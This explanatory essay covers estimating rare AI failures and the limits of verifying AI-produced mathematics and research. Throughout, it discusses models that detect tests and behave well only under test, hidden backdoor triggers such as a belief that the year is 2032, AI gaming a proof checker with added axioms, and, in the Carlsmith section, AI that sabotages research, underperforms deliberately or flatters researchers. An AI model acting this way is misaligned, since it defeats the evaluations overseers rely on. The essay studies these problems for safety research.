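If K is a million and the developer wants at most one failure in a million uses, the failure rate in the test distribution must be no higher than one in a trillion. This is one reason to estimate such tiny probabilities. Someone still has to choose a distribution that includes every important kind of input. When an audience member asked how anyone could include triggers that nobody had thought of, Hilton suggested randomising the details that people can't fill in convincingly, in the hope that some combinations would be realistic.

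### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave well in a test only because it detects the test. Suppose a model would fail on 1% of prompts in real use but recognises nine out of ten test prompts and behaves well on those. It then fails on only 0.1% of test prompts, and its chance of completing 520 test prompts without failing rises from 0.5% to 59%. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts in both tests and real use has only a 7% chance. The more dangerous model is therefore eight times as likely to pass, which would mislead a tester who assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in real use.

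If a model recognises every test, more prompts won't help estimate how often it fails outside tests. Forecasting from the riskiest queries won't either, because all the measured probabilities come from the model's behaviour under test. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling has the same problem. Their unsafe version may give many harmful answers, but the weights correct for how likely the original model was to give those answers to the same test question, so the estimate can be accurate only for behaviour in tests. Kaur similarly argues that a company might measure an expert campaign's success rate on an unsafe model that doesn't hide anything, then treat the campaign's failure against a model that does as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

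Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately do worse when they detect that they are being tested. None of these studies measured how much this would distort an estimate of rare failures, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

Hilton thinks that methods that look inside the model have the best chance of estimating rare failures. He imagines a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Researchers could feed it newspaper articles with false dates, but it might detect other details that don't fit, such as the president's name. Suppose three separate neurons each check one such detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three checks are satisfied. If a random article has a one in 1,000 chance of satisfying each check, independently of the others, a researcher who understood this part of the network could estimate the chance of misbehaviour as one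 in a billion without finding an article that triggers it. Developers could then reject or retrain the model.

So far this is only a proposal. ARC's best extrapolation method for language models used only the last layer of activations, and Hilton acknowledged that researchers might not be able to find a deliberately hidden trigger without a hint about where to look.

### Failures that nobody defined

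Every estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues looked for fixed sentences, which would miss the same instructions in a different order. Their keyword test would catch some of those, but it could miss an answer that gave useful help without the keyword. An AI judge can recognise many more kinds of harm, but it also makes mistakes. If a judge misses half of all harmful answers, the true rate will be about twice the estimate. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, the estimate for that kind will be zero, and more sampling will only make the developer more confident in that estimate.

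False alarms inflate estimates most when failures are rarest, as they do for the rarest successes in a drug screen. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate will be about a thousand times too high unless people check the flagged answers.

The existing experiments cover only simple events, such as a single token, one answer or a multiple-choice question. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to break out of a test environment, and many of them would look harmless to a judge that saw each one separately. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations by simulating the user, but haven't tried it. When a member of Hilton's audience raised the same concern, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to cover long interactions and any programs the model runs during them, a goal he called "scarily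 ambitious".

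## What changes when AI systems do the searching?

AI systems can now propose proofs, programs and experiments far more cheaply than people can, but somebody still has to find out which ones work. If a candidate costs g to propose and v to check, and a share p of candidates work, a searcher spends on average

(g + v) / p

for each success. Suppose that 1% of candidates work, and that AI cuts the cost of proposing one from 100 to 1.

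| Cost of checking a candidate | Cost per success before | Cost per success after | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,010 | 110 | 91 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 100,100 | 1.1 |

The searcher gets almost the whole hundredfold saving when checking is cheap, but hardly any of it when checking is expensive. In the expensive case, she may even lose if the AI's candidates work less often than people's. If only 0.5% of them worked, a success in the last row would cost 200,200, nearly twice as much as before, while one in the first row would still cost only 220.

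### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematical results are unusually easy to check because a computer can verify every step of a proof that an AI writes in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used Lean to test five models on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026.

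Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of five AI models on 68 conjectures. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one of them by finding a counterexample. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, including the first run, Astra solved five problems at least once.

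| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,500 in total, out of more than $220,000 for all attempts, so failures accounted for over 97% of the cost. The first run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. The three additional problems cost roughly $67,000 each.

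Repeating an attempt was much less useful than it would have been if the attempts were independent. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at these five problems and in none of 172 attempts at other problems. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would probably have been spread across about a dozen problems.

The failures were also weak evidence about whether AI could solve the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks later solutions, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. A researcher who gave up on a problem because Astra failed at it in August might have seen it solved within two months.

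### Protecting the check

An AI that searches for anything the computer will accept may find a way to cheat, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. The test described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with a program called Comparator, which compares the AI's statement and definitions with trusted copies, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof in an isolated environment.

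The search for proofs thus depends on excluding every loophole in the checker, because an AI needs only one. The people who build the checker still have to trust the core of Lean, Comparator itself and the isolated environment.

Somebody also has to translate the problem into Lean correctly. Epoch AI could use statements from an existing library for 50 of the 68 conjectures. It had AI translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed those translations because no program can tell whether a formal statement matches what Erdős meant.

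Checking by computer can be expensive too. An OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, about distances between points in a plane, in 18 pages. The Lean version of the proof took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. In Epoch AI's test, a model might therefore have found a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

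Some problems avoid this burden because their solution is an object that a short program can test, such as a graph with a certain property. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems require a general proof instead. Even where a test exists, it may be impossible to pass. An earlier Epoch AI collection consists of problems with such tests, and its makers estimate that 10–40% of them have no solution of the required form.

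### What readers found in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

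If each family answers one of those problems and every result is correct, the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 4,000 figure. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, has complained that companies usually announce successes and not failures. When OpenAI published ten results in August, for example, it said finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at its usual prices, a figure Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure excludes any problems the model had failed to solve, so it can't be compared with Epoch AI's $220,000.

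OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts for the withdrawals, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit.

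Mathematicians and AI systems build on earlier results, so one wrong sign could invalidate three papers. If someone relies on five unverified results, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, more than 200 still depended on human readers. Two mathematicians working together for a week on each would need about four years to check them. At three hours per result, the model would have produced them in less than a month of continuous computing.

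By late November there was still no general verdict on the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of it to be correct or fixable, but with errors, some perhaps serious, among the results without a Lean version. According to Infobae, other papers needed corrections for faults that had invalidated their conclusions. The writing varied a great deal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

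A Lean proof doesn't always verify the argument in the paper published with it, either. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

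A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The ten results of August 2026 came with Lean proofs, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

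A proof also cannot show how an AI arrived at it. OpenAI said that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

By making searches easier, AI may also lead mathematicians to share less with one another. In September, Tao warned that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first (quoted in Willison, 2026). This gives mathematicians who have worked out where to look a reason to keep quiet. If they do, everyone else has to search with less guidance.

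### When only experts can judge

Without a formal check, researchers have to rely on one another's judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which thirty experts refereed 39 AI-written proofs for ten problems, with two or three referees per proof. For seven of the problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. The referees could assess originality and clarity, which Lean can't, but the organisers would have to repeat the whole effort for every new AI system.

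Outside mathematics, experts may not agree on what a correct answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried AI agents on two research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

This fits the table above. An agent can run its code, see an error message and try again with almost no effort. It gets no such signal about whether an experiment answers the question or whether the answer matters. But two cases are weak evidence about how often agents would fail. If they succeeded 75% of the time, they would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. The original authors may also have judged the agents' approach partly by how much it resembled their own.

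### A generator that does exactly what it should

Even a perfect check covers only what somebody thought to ask. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates this in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. A man asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. He builds it, it works as promised, and he shares the plans online. But the design can also easily be turned into a bomb. He would have learned this if he had asked the model, but he didn't think to. Nobody can take back the published plans, and people eventually discover that they can make thermonuclear weapons at home.

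The search was a complete success. The man needed one design that worked, and he tested it before he shared it. The failure came from a use of the design that he had never considered.

One reader objected that building a bomb takes more than a design, and that the huge amount of electricity involved would attract a government's attention. These points make home fusion bombs an unlikely danger, but Wentworth's argument requires only that some useful design has a harmful use its inventor overlooks. Another reader called the story misuse, because the AI had done what its user wanted, and suggested controlling access to the model. Wentworth had already said that restricting access was necessary but not enough, since a small group of well-meaning users could make the same mistake.

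One could reply that a better assistant would raise the danger without being asked. One of Wentworth's readers imagined an AI that keeps talking to the man until he clearly understands and accepts the consequences for society. The AI might instead infer that he wouldn't want cheap power if it put the world at risk. The reader doubted the second idea because an AI might become too confident in a mistaken view of what people want, or manipulate them.

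Wentworth agrees that an AI able to judge the safety of its own answers could be extremely safe, but says one won't appear by itself. Its designers have to build that ability in, so they have to ask at least some of the right questions beforehand. He compares such an AI to a table saw that stops when it touches skin, which protects people who forget to be careful.

He prefers to rely on designers because they have to get the answer right only once. Suppose they have a 10% chance of overlooking a danger, while each of 5,000 users has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The designers have a 90% chance of avoiding the mistake, but the chance that every user avoids it is 0.999^5000, or less than 1%.

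Another reader replied that people have become better at handling dangerous technology over the centuries, so mistakes could become rarer fast enough to keep their total number small. As with repeated attempts at superintelligence, this argument holds only if the danger falls quickly and people survive the early mistakes.

Another suggestion was for the designers to keep the model to themselves and first ask it how to align AI. Wentworth expected the same difficulty. A well-meaning user wouldn't know which questions to ask to check that the answer covered all the major dangers. And a model that imitates human writing might answer as a person would, even if it could do better.

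### Automating safety research

AI can already contribute to safety research when people say exactly what they want fixed. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten specified failures. Once people have specified a failure and how to measure it, an AI can search through many changes and keep those that make the failure less common.

Reducing ten specified failures gives no direct evidence about an eleventh that nobody specified. A change that reduces the ten might also reduce the eleventh, have no effect on it or make it worse. Developers could learn something by withholding a few known failures from the automated researchers and checking whether the researchers' changes reduce those too, although the withheld failures would still be ones that people had thought of.

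Statisticians have a way to estimate how many failures remain unfound, which biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 failures, a second team finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all failures. That suggests a total of

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The teams have found 25 different failures, so about five remain. If both teams are copies of one AI model, the method can mislead badly. They might each find 20 failures, with 18 in common. The estimated total would then be about 22, which is how many they have already found. The developers would conclude that almost none were left, but the copies may share the same blind spots.

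Carlsmith, the philosopher who expects people to learn from failures they survive, wants AI systems that do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Human researchers are slow and scarce, so they might not keep up if AI also speeds up the development of more capable AI. He thinks the main difficulty may be evaluating the AI systems' work, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. They might cheat on a test, tell researchers what they want to hear, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

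He distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or formal methods from what he calls conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it.

| Kind of work | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured score | See whether the number improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on tasks |
| Ordinary empirical science | Run experiments and test predictions | Testing a way for AI to help people supervise other AI |
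| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Identifying new threats, or judging a safety case |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, because scientists have a good record of recognising sound empirical work, and companies that want AI to do biology or physics will have to solve similar problems. He is much less confident about the third, because philosophers and futurists often disagree for decades, and an AI that learned from their approval might learn to be persuasive instead of right.

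Conceptual questions can become empirical. For example, researchers could test some ideas about AI deception once models became capable enough. Carlsmith also hopes to use the easier empirical work to help with the harder conceptual work. Automated researchers could run many experiments on ways to supervise AI or reveal what happens inside a model. People could then decide how far to trust the AI's conceptual work partly by examining the system that produced it, as they might trust a colleague whose methods and motives they know.

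An AI that secretly sought power could spoil this plan by sabotaging the research it was asked to do or deliberately performing below its ability. It could also behave well in the experiments people used to decide whether to trust it.

Researchers' views of conceptual work in alignment range from seeing it as almost the only kind that matters to thinking it nearly irrelevant. Carlsmith expects that people will need a good deal of it to make superintelligence safe, but probably no major conceptual advance to build the first trustworthy automated researchers. Even then, before relying on the AIs' help, humans would have to combine many experimental results into an argument that the AIs were safe to use. They would also have to judge that argument, which he accepts is partly conceptual work.
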